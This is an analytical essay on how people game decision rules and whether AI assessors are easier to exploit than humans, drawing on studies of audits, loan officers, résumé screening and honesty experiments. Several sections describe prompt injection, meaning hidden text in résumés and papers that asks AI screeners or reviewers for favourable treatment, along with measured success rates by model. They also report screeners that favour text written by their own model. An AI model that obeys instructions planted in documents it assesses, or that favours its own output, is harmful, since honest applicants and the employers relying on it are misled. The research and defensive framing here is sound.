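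A 20% chance of getting caught is enough to deter this applicant, since faking is then no better for them than honest effort. Raising the chance to 40% prevents no further gaming by people like this, but it costs more and exposes more honest people to false accusations. Suppose the lender has 1,000 honest applicants, and its checks wrongly flag honest people a tenth as often as they detect fakes. Doubling the detection rate would raise the number of false accusations from 20 to 40. For this reason, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that audits do the most good at the level that just deters gaming. If applicants differ in how much they would lose by getting caught, the best level may leave some still faking, because the added expense and false accusations would outweigh the benefit of deterring the last few.

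The lender can also deter people with harsher penalties instead of more checks, because applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by what they would lose. In the example, a 4% chance of losing 10 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 2. Because checks cost money, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will tend to prefer rare checks and severe penalties. Someone who counted that harm would prefer more checks and milder penalties, because a wrongly accused person suffers more when the penalty is severe. Small businesses suffered this kind of harm when federal agents seized their accounts over innocent cash deposits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that law or limited liability caps the penalty. Without a cap, a firm could deter gaming with almost no checks, but the few honest people it wrongly caught would be punished severely.

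## What does a learned AI model change?

Gaming is older than AI, since householders and shipowners gamed rules that a clerk could apply with pen and paper, but AI could make it worse. A learned model is a rule whose details a computer has fitted to data, and it may rely on features that make no sense to people. If it is a language model, it may also follow instructions in the documents it is meant to assess. The people it assesses can now ask an AI for help. When many institutions use the same model, one trick may work on all of them.

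### Decisions that depend on tiny changes

A learned model can reverse its decision because of a difference that no person would notice. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples, and have studied them mostly in image classifiers. The simplest explanation uses a model that multiplies each of $n$ features by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and says yes if the total is above zero. If someone moves every feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps, the score rises by

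$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|.$$

Suppose the features are the 10,000 pixels of a photograph, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would be practically invisible, but it would raise the score by 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. Many neural networks behave much like a simple sum when the changes are very small, even though they aren't one.

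This is of little use to most borrowers, because a credit score depends on far fewer features, most of them take money or effort to change, and the borrower would need to know the weights. The risk is greater when the person being assessed supplies the raw material, such as a photograph or a piece of writing. Twenty years ago, spammers tried to get past filters in a cruder way, by adding innocent words that a reader would have noticed.

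Some job applicants are assessed on features nearly as obscure as pixels. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications assessed by pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database by how they played. If those staff happened to hesitate before clicking, hesitation could count in an applicant's favour even if it had nothing to do with the job.

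Hesitating takes no effort, so anyone who knew about such a feature could game it very easily. But applicants had little chance to find out about it. The company stored their results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, so they couldn't keep playing differently to see what changed.

### Documents that give orders

A language model that screens job applications receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé together, as text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but models don't do this reliably and can treat a sentence in the résumé as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. People who bricked up windows to reduce their window tax changed what the rule measured, whereas a successful injection replaces the rule for one case. A clerk might also follow a forged memo from the boss, but would be suspicious of one found inside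 an applicant's résumé.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, from 14 universities in eight countries, with hidden text meant to get positive feedback from AI reviewers, according to The Japan Times. Most were in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. The true number is probably higher, because authors could include the text while a paper is under review and remove it before publication.

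One co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI, according to Smithsonian Magazine. That defence is weak, because a trap only needs to reveal that a reviewer used AI, and following these instructions would consistently have benefited the authors. But the complaint about reviewers has some basis. In a survey reported in Nature, more than half of researchers said they used AI in peer review, often against the rules.

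Those rules vary by publisher and conference. Elsevier bans AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. Among large machine-learning conferences, ICML's 2026 policy lets reviewers use some language models, and ICLR now treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured how well such instructions work. They had 12 language models review 898 conference papers, with and without a hidden request for a positive review. The table covers five of the models and about 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, which the models scored out of 10.

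| Model | Papers it scored below 8 without the hidden text | Of those, share whose score rose with it | Of those, share that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.4% | 29.4% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash looks by far the easiest to manipulate, but it judged papers poorly even without manipulation. It gave 87% of them at least 8 out of 10, so few authors needed to manipulate it. The results also depended on the papers. GPT-4o-mini raised the scores of 96% of its low-rated papers from another conference, NeurIPS 2022. Li and colleagues did not test any defences, and the effects would presumably be much smaller at a conference that removed hidden text before the model read a paper.

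Newer models aren't always more resistant. *INFUSE* (2026) tested injections against AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, and 19.6% of the attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but 8.4% for GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model that predates GPT-5.4. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, and neither study shows how those would do.

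### What job applicants hide

Job applicants also hide text in their résumés, but it seldom contains instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that a computer could read but a person couldn't see. They found such text in 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained only information, such as lists of skills or invented experience. By their figures, about one résumé in 1,400 of all those searched contained an instruction to the screener.

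Hiding skills in a résumé is the same keyword stuffing that website owners used in the 1990s, and some of the résumés with hidden skills dated from 2019, before employers commonly used language models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer keywords to instructions because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction may be lost in that step. In the dataset that covers the longest period, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by late 2025. Publicity about prompt injection may have caused the rise, and fear of getting caught may have caused the fall.

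The study doesn't show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which planted self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few others did it, but stopped working once it became widespread.

HireEZ's own systems now check résumés for hidden text. The cheaper of its two methods, at about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, flags text that is in the file but practically invisible on the page. About 14% of its flags were false, often because of decorative text or remnants of a template. At that rate, roughly 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants had hidden nothing on purpose, and an employer that rejected everyone flagged would be rejecting them because of their page design.

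In MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), one recruiter declined to blame the applicants, arguing that hiring systems reward people who can talk to machines over people who can do the job.

### Advice from a language model

Until recently, someone who wanted expert help gaming a rule had to pay a consultant. *How Strategic Agents Respond* tested whether language models could provide that help without seeing the rule. The study simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked three models how each person should divide their effort. The table compares the average gain in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the gain from a theoretical best response based on the actual rule.

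| Decision | Features people could change | Theoretical best response | GPT-4o's advice | GPT-5's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 4 | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.312 |
| Public assistance | 3 | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| Law school | 2 | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| Income over $50,000 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Loan | 5 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The advice came close to the theoretical response in most settings, and sometimes did better because the models told people to put in more effort than the higher score was worth. But it did almost nothing to raise the loan score. The lender's rule happened to reward having more property loans, so most of the effort in the theoretical response went into adding them. GPT-5 instead recommended what a sensible human adviser would: less debt, a higher income and lower use of credit limits.

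That advice may have been better for the lender. When the study judged creditworthiness with a more complex model than the lender's own, following GPT-5's advice improved it by 0.092, while the theoretical response improved it by only 0.025. Neither made much difference when the study treated the lender's rule as the true measure of creditworthiness. An adviser who knows what a rule is meant to detect, but not how it works, can do little except recommend real improvement. A language model that knew the rule's weights would be more useful for gaming, since it could do the arithmetic that most people got wrong in the college-application experiment.

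### When good writing becomes cheap

Language models have already made one proxy for ability, the carefully tailored job application, much easier to fake. Tailoring an application used to take effort, and able workers were more willing to make that effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short projects. Tailored applications used to indicate ability, but they became far less informative after language models spread. The researchers estimate that without this signal, employers hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

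*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that cover letters on Freelancer lost value as a signal. Employers there can still look at reviews of a worker's past projects, but according to the study, the loss could do more harm in job markets where employers have less other information about applicants. The letter stops being useful even if all the applicants just want help with their grammar and don't intend to game anything.

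### Do AI screeners prefer AI writing?

If employers use language models to read applications, applicants might gain by having a language model write theirs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés people had written before language models were common. They had various models rewrite the opening summary, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for writing quality, they found that the major models were biased towards their own versions by 67 to 82 percentage points. A bias of 80 points means the model picks its own version nine times out of ten.

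Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. Telling the screener to ignore who had written a text, or combining several models' votes, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage in a real application, because the screener was given only the two summaries. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, also tested letters alongside the full CV. Eleven models wrote letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored them out of 10. The most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above average when the screeners were given only the letters, but the largest advantage was 0.12 points when they were also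 given the CV. Some screeners still slightly preferred their own letters, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

Small differences can still lose someone a job when many applicants are close together. In the worst combination that Pagan and colleagues tested, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote the letters. Screeners consistently marked down letters by the two small models that people can run free on a laptop. Because AI wrote all the letters, the experiment doesn't show how a person's own letter would have done.

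Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preferences to ordinary properties of the text, such as readability and how closely the letter matched the job advertisement. They found little sign that models detect hidden markers in one another's writing. An applicant could therefore gain much of the advantage by editing a letter by hand, and an employer could in principle stop rewarding style.

### One trick for every employer

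Companies that once relied on their own recruiters now often buy screening from the same few suppliers. Of the pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied, 42 screened applicants for more than one company. An applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would also be rejected by it at the others, and a trick that got past the model would work at all of them. Some other decisions already relied on rules that covered a whole country or market. One tonnage formula applied to every British merchant ship, and many American lenders use FICO scores.

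Different models can also agree more than separate employers would. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got no recommendation from any model, which is more than chance would explain. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of getting none below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. But when Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got at least one recommendation. The study shows that models share rejections, and it is reasonable to expect that they would share exploits too, but the study contains no evidence of gaming.

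Employers who choose different language models may get less varied decisions than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, nine screeners also gave similar rankings to the letters that different models wrote for a candidate. The average rank correlation was 0.63, though only 0.27 when the screeners also saw the CV. A letter that one screener ranks highly will probably rank highly with others. Hidden instructions carry over less well, since the same text that changed most of Gemini 3 Flash's low scores had little effect on GPT-5.4.

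Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider the objection that a single shared algorithm makes gaming too easy. They conclude that arguments about how much control applicants should have point in both directions, because a shared algorithm can also make it harder for people to improve their results. They add that discrimination and other problems may be easier to detect and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. Exploits should also be easier to detect and remove, provided that everyone using the algorithm receives the correction. When Fair Isaac changed its score to discourage piggybacking, some lenders kept using the old version. A company that runs one model for all its clients can replace it for everyone at once.

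### Why a learned model can be harder to game

A complex rule is harder to game when people have to guess how it works. A householder could work out the window tax by counting up to ten windows, but three language models failed to guess a loan rule with only five changeable features. Complexity offers less protection if people can practise. An applicant who suspects that an employer uses a popular chatbot can ask the same chatbot to score successive drafts. The employer's exact instructions remain secret, but different screeners favour similar applications, which suggests that an approximate copy of the employer's screener would often be good enough.

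A company can also update a model much faster than Parliament could replace a tonnage formula, which stayed in force for over sixty years. But an employer that rents a language model depends on the supplier to improve it, and the *INFUSE* results show that a later or larger model may be easier to manipulate. The employer can more easily change the processing around the model, for example by removing invisible text from every résumé before the model reads it.

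Digital systems also keep a record of every application, which helps a rule-maker find gaming long after it happened. Zhang and colleagues could search résumés going back to 2019 with a detector that nobody had at the time. Because the pymetrics models always produced the same output from the same data, Bommasani and colleagues could replay millions of decisions. A company that discovered an exploit could also replay its decisions to find out who had benefited, whereas it couldn't rerun an old interview. However, the record doesn't include the drafts that applicants tested at home, and it is useful only if somebody examines it.

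The window tax was public and stayed the same for years at a time, so it is only a partial guide to models that may be neither transparent nor fixed. Search engines and spam filters are closer precedents, because their operators hide the details and keep changing them. But not every operator of an AI system does this. An employer that pastes résumés into a public chatbot with the same instructions all year is applying a rule nearly as fixed as a statute, and applicants can partly reproduce it by subscribing to the same chatbot.

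## Are human decision-makers harder to game, and should machines meet a stricter standard?

Employers and lenders have to choose between a machine and the people they can actually hire, so a machine that can be fooled should be compared with those people rather than with an ideal human judge. A fair test would give human and machine assessors the same applicants, with the same amount to gain and the same chance to prepare. Nobody seems to have run one. Researchers have instead compared how people present themselves to human and machine assessors and how often they lie to each. They have also studied what bank staff do when a computer makes the decision.

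### Faking in job interviews

Job interviewers judge how well candidates will work largely from what they say about themselves. Psychologists call candidates' efforts to control the impression they make "impression management", and call it "faking" when candidates misrepresent themselves. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, cite earlier research showing that faking is common and is associated with worse job performance. Faking is most likely when candidates think they know what the assessor is looking for and which answers will be rated well. Candidates can learn both from an interviewer who asks everyone about teamwork, about as well as they can from a published scoring rule.

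An interviewer can ask for an example, notice a rehearsed answer or ring a former employer. But interviewers can also warm to a candidate for reasons unrelated to the job, and candidates dress and talk accordingly. Much interview advice is about making a good impression, and the same advice works with many employers because interviewers tend to like similar things.

### Loan officers and the passing grade

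Human decision-makers can also game the process themselves. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a controlled experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. The rate at which they issued loans rose by 31%, loan size by 15% and the default rate by 28%. The new pay gave officers a reason to approve these loans even if borrowers had found no new way to game the decision.

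A bank could respond by basing the decision on a computed rating instead of its officers' judgment. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank that had done this. The officer typed in the customer's details, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The software rejected applications rated worse than 14, and from January 2009 those rated worse than 11. Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. Their bonus, up to 25% of salary, depended on the loans they made and not on whether borrowers repaid.

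The bank's main systems kept only the last attempt for each application, but one risk-management database had recorded them all, generally without the officers' knowledge. In one case, an officer entered a €4,000 loan request from a customer with debts of €23,000, and the application was rejected with a rating of 12. The officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income by €50 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, changed them back to €10,000 and issued the loan.

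The pattern is much the same across all the applications. After the 2009 change, officers averaged 1.93 attempts when the first rating was 11, which passed, and 2.76 when it was 12, which failed. Before the change, the jump came between 14 and 15, from 2.09 attempts to 3.23.

Some of these officers could have been correcting honest mistakes, but if they all were, loans that took many attempts should have turned out no worse than others with the same final rating. Among loans with the worst passing grade of 14, 12.2% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those with one or two. Under the stricter threshold, the figures for loans rated 11 were 10.1% and 7.8%. Further from the threshold there was no significant difference. Defaults were also more common when officers had made their changes quickly, and when they had reduced a customer's recorded debts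 or expenses, which needed less paperwork than adding income.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that manipulation was widespread and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. It puts the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity.

This counts against the idea that adding a person to an automated process makes it safer. The bank had removed its officers' discretion over the decision but left them control of the data, as New York had with the teachers who graded their own school's Regents exams. It isn't evidence that borrowers can fool a human judge, because the officers were the ones gaming a computed rule.

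### How people present themselves to an AI

Goergen and colleagues ran 12 studies with 13,342 people to test whether candidates behave differently when they expect an AI to assess them. In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, they advertised the same event-planning job twice, saying in one version that an AI would assess applications and in the other that a person would. Applicants who expected an AI rated themselves as more analytical, averaging 4.41 on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), compared with 4.02 for those who expected a person. The researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement, but later randomised experiments found the same tendency.

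In one of those experiments, a group described themselves without expecting any assessment. On average, they rated how analytical their approach to tasks was at 5.42 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. People who expected an assessment apparently adjusted their answers, and the adjustment was more than twice as large for the AI.

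In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, hoping for a place in a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if they all come first, and to 18 if the list favours neither kind. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

The participants were responding to a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than people who faced a human. Nothing in the studies suggests that an actual AI screener would have rewarded the adjustment, so candidates may gain nothing from it, while the employer still gets a distorted account of them. Telling people that an AI would do the first stages and a human would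 make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

These adjustments could change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 for being analytical, 27% of participants would have qualified when they expected an AI to assess them but not when they expected a human to. Some of this difference is probably ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way several days apart.

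I don't think the results show that people game AI assessors more than human ones in general. Goergen and colleagues chose to measure analytical thinking because people associate it with AI. On other measures, people who expected an AI described themselves as less creative and less concerned with ethical and social questions than people who expected a human. Those who expected a human may have been exaggerating, and human assessors may attract a different kind of faking.

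### Lying to a person and to a machine

Outright lies are easier to compare, because an experimenter can know the truth. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 people in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, with 2 Swiss francs for each success. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but honest people succeed half the time on average. If people report a share $m$ of their failures as successes, the share of successes they report is $p=\tfrac12(1+m)$, so

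$$m=2p-1.$$

A group that reports 62% successes has therefore lied about 24% of its failures. By this measure, people who reported to an experimenter in a voice call cheated 7.6% of the time, and people who filled in an online form cheated 23.4% of the time. Speaking rather than typing explained little of the difference. People cheated 11.8% of the time in a text chat with a person, and 20.2% of the time when they spoke to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

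People who dealt with a machine were also more willing to tell implausible lies. If everyone were honest, about 5.5% would report eight or more successes, but 8.4% did in the human conditions and 20.9% in the machine conditions. In a second experiment, participants could choose between the call and the form. Those who had earlier reported suspiciously good luck were more likely to choose the form.

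Neither the form nor the recording judged anything, so the study measures how willing people are to lie to a machine, not how easily they get away with it. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), participants who lied could get caught. Each of 170 students drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number in private. One winner per session would receive €15 times the number they reported. The students didn't know that nearly all the cards were 2s.

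Write $a$ for the number on the card and $r$ for the number reported. The auditor checked a winner's report with probability $r/10$ and, if it was too high, penalised it with probability $(r-a)/r$. The chance of a penalty was therefore

$$\frac{r}{10}\times\frac{r-a}{r}=\frac{r-a}{10}.$$

A winner who had drawn a 2 could report it and get €30. Reporting a 6 instead gave a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, or €60 on average. The students knew these rules in six of the ten sessions. In the other four, they knew only that a person or an algorithm would decide whether to check and whether to reduce the payment.

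| Auditor | Checking rules | Honest | Exaggerated a little | Claimed the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | known | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine | known | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Human | hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine | hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

When the students knew the rules, it made almost no difference whether a person or a machine applied them. When the rules were hidden, nearly half of those facing a machine claimed the maximum. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people see overreporting to a person as wrong, but see overreporting to a machine whose rules they don't know as a gamble. Each group had only 38 to 48 students, and the differences in how many people lied at all were not statistically significant, so the percentages could easily change in a larger study.

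If the result holds up, it is a problem for organisations that keep their fraud checks secret. Secrecy makes it harder to work out the best lie, but the students in this experiment also told bigger lies when the checks were secret, especially to a machine. They faced only one decision and could not lose money overall, whereas a taxpayer who gets caught can lose far more than the lie would have gained.

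### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about whether officials should apply precise instructions or use their judgement. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a judge decides what was unreasonable. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which is a rule, and any transaction that looks suspicious, which is a standard.

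Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard tends to cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to guess what it requires, and a judge has to work out the answer for each case. A rule is therefore likely to be cheaper when it will govern many similar cases, which is also when organisations are most tempted to automate.

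When people can easily find out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to comply, but they can also more easily find out how to avoid it. English householders knew that the window tax began at ten windows. If the law had instead taxed "houses of evident comfort", no owner could have known which window to brick up, and an inspector could have counted fresh bricks as evidence of comfort. For much the same reason, many tax systems now add a general ban on abusive avoidance schemes to their detailed rules.

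Honest people can't predict how such a standard will be applied either, so cautious ones will stay further from the line than they need to. Two inspectors may also treat identical houses differently. Discretion lets officials sell favorable decisions or deny them to people they dislike. Assessors took bribes even under the window tax, where anyone could count the windows from the street, and a bribe for calling a house uncomfortable would have been harder to detect. A standard also rewards people who argue well after the event, so some of the effort that would have gone into bricking up windows goes into hiring lawyers instead.

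Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. In these terms, a credit model with a thousand features is a very complex rule, because its content is settled before anyone applies. Applicants who can't see inside it may find it as unpredictable as a standard. But a standard is awkward to plan around because someone looks at the case afterwards and can ask whether the applicant was trying to game the decision. The model lacks that later review. Giving a language model a vague instruction, such as to pick the most suitable candidates, restores some of a standard's flexibility, but not its uncertainty if applicants can try out drafts on the same model.

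### Why machines might need a stricter standard

The case for demanding more of machines begins with how developers measure accuracy. They usually test a model on past cases, and most of the people in those cases weren't trying to exploit that model. Suppose a machine makes mistakes in 2% of honest cases but in every case where the applicant uses a known exploit. A human assessor makes mistakes in 5% of honest cases and falls for a quarter of attempts to deceive. If a share $q$ of applicants try it, the error rates are

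$$\text{machine: } 0.02(1-q)+q \qquad\qquad \text{human: } 0.05(1-q)+0.25q.$$

| Applicants who use an exploit | Machine's error rate | Human's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 3.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 7.0% |

The machine is worse once exploiters exceed about 3.8% of applicants, but a test on honest cases measures only the top row. The numbers are invented, but the reversal does happen. Lowd and Meek compared two spam filters, and the one that did better on ordinary email was easier to defeat once spammers could test it.

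The errors also fall on different people. Out of 10,000 applicants at the break-even point, about 385 are exploiters. The machine wrongly rejects 192 honest people and accepts all 385 exploiters, while the human wrongly rejects 481 honest people and accepts 96 exploiters. A lender that loses thousands on each fraudulent loan would prefer the human well before exploiters reached 3.8% of applicants, while an honest applicant might still prefer the machine well above that share.

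The table uses the same rate of attempted deception for both assessors, which favors the machine. A trick that always works will attract more users than one that works a quarter of the time, and the Zurich experiment suggests that some people who would lie to a machine wouldn't lie to a person. If 1% of applicants try to deceive the human and 10% try to deceive the machine, the figures become 5.2% for the human and 11.8% for the machine.

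An exploit can also spread suddenly, particularly if many institutions share a model. Suppose someone posts one online and 30% of applicants use it the following month, raising the machine's error rate from 2% to 31%. A benefits office can plan for a steady 5% of wrong payments, but a month at 31% could empty its budget. Human assessors can fall for a popular trick too, but they don't all fall for it in the same way, and some will mention it to a colleague.

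### Why that may not mean higher accuracy

One reply is that human decision-makers have the same defect. Few employers test their interviewers on honest candidates, let alone on coached ones, so most organisations could only guess at the 5% and 25% figures in the example. Interview technique is also widely known. If 30% of candidates try to deceive the interviewer, the interviewer's error rate is 11%, and the machine is more accurate as long as fewer than about 9% of candidates exploit it. Attacks on machines also don't always succeed. In the *INFUSE* tests of AI agents, about a fifth did on average. If a fifth of attacks succeeded in the example, instead of all of them, the machine would be more accurate than the human however many people attacked it.

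Audits can help more than greater accuracy in the ordinary sense, so a regulator that demanded 99% accuracy on a standard test would be asking for the less useful improvement. If the machine never made a mistake about an honest applicant, the break-even share of exploiters would rise only from 3.8% to 6.25%. If the organisation instead left the model alone and introduced audits that caught half the exploits without flagging honest people, it would rise to 10.7%.

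The European bank could have discouraged its officers' manipulation without changing the rating model. It checked the paperwork for only a random sample of loans and hardly used its database, which recorded every rating attempt. It could have started, at little expense, by checking loans that barely passed after three or more attempts.

Holding machines to a stricter standard than humans can also lead to more mistakes. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people expect an unrealistic level of transparency from automated decisions, possibly because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own. They would require a machine to give roughly the kind of reasons we accept from a person, not a full account of its inner workings. Their argument is about explanations, but it also applies fairly well to gaming. If a regulator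 in the example doesn't allow the machine to be used until nobody can exploit it, the human keeps making the decisions. With 1% of applicants using an exploit, that means 520 mistakes per 10,000 cases instead of 298.

I think machines should face a stricter standard for how quickly their operators notice and stop a new exploit. If the exploit that 30% of applicants use works all year, the machine's error rate for the year is 31%. If the operator finds and closes it within two weeks, the rate is about 3.1%, which is still below the human's 5% error rate when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.
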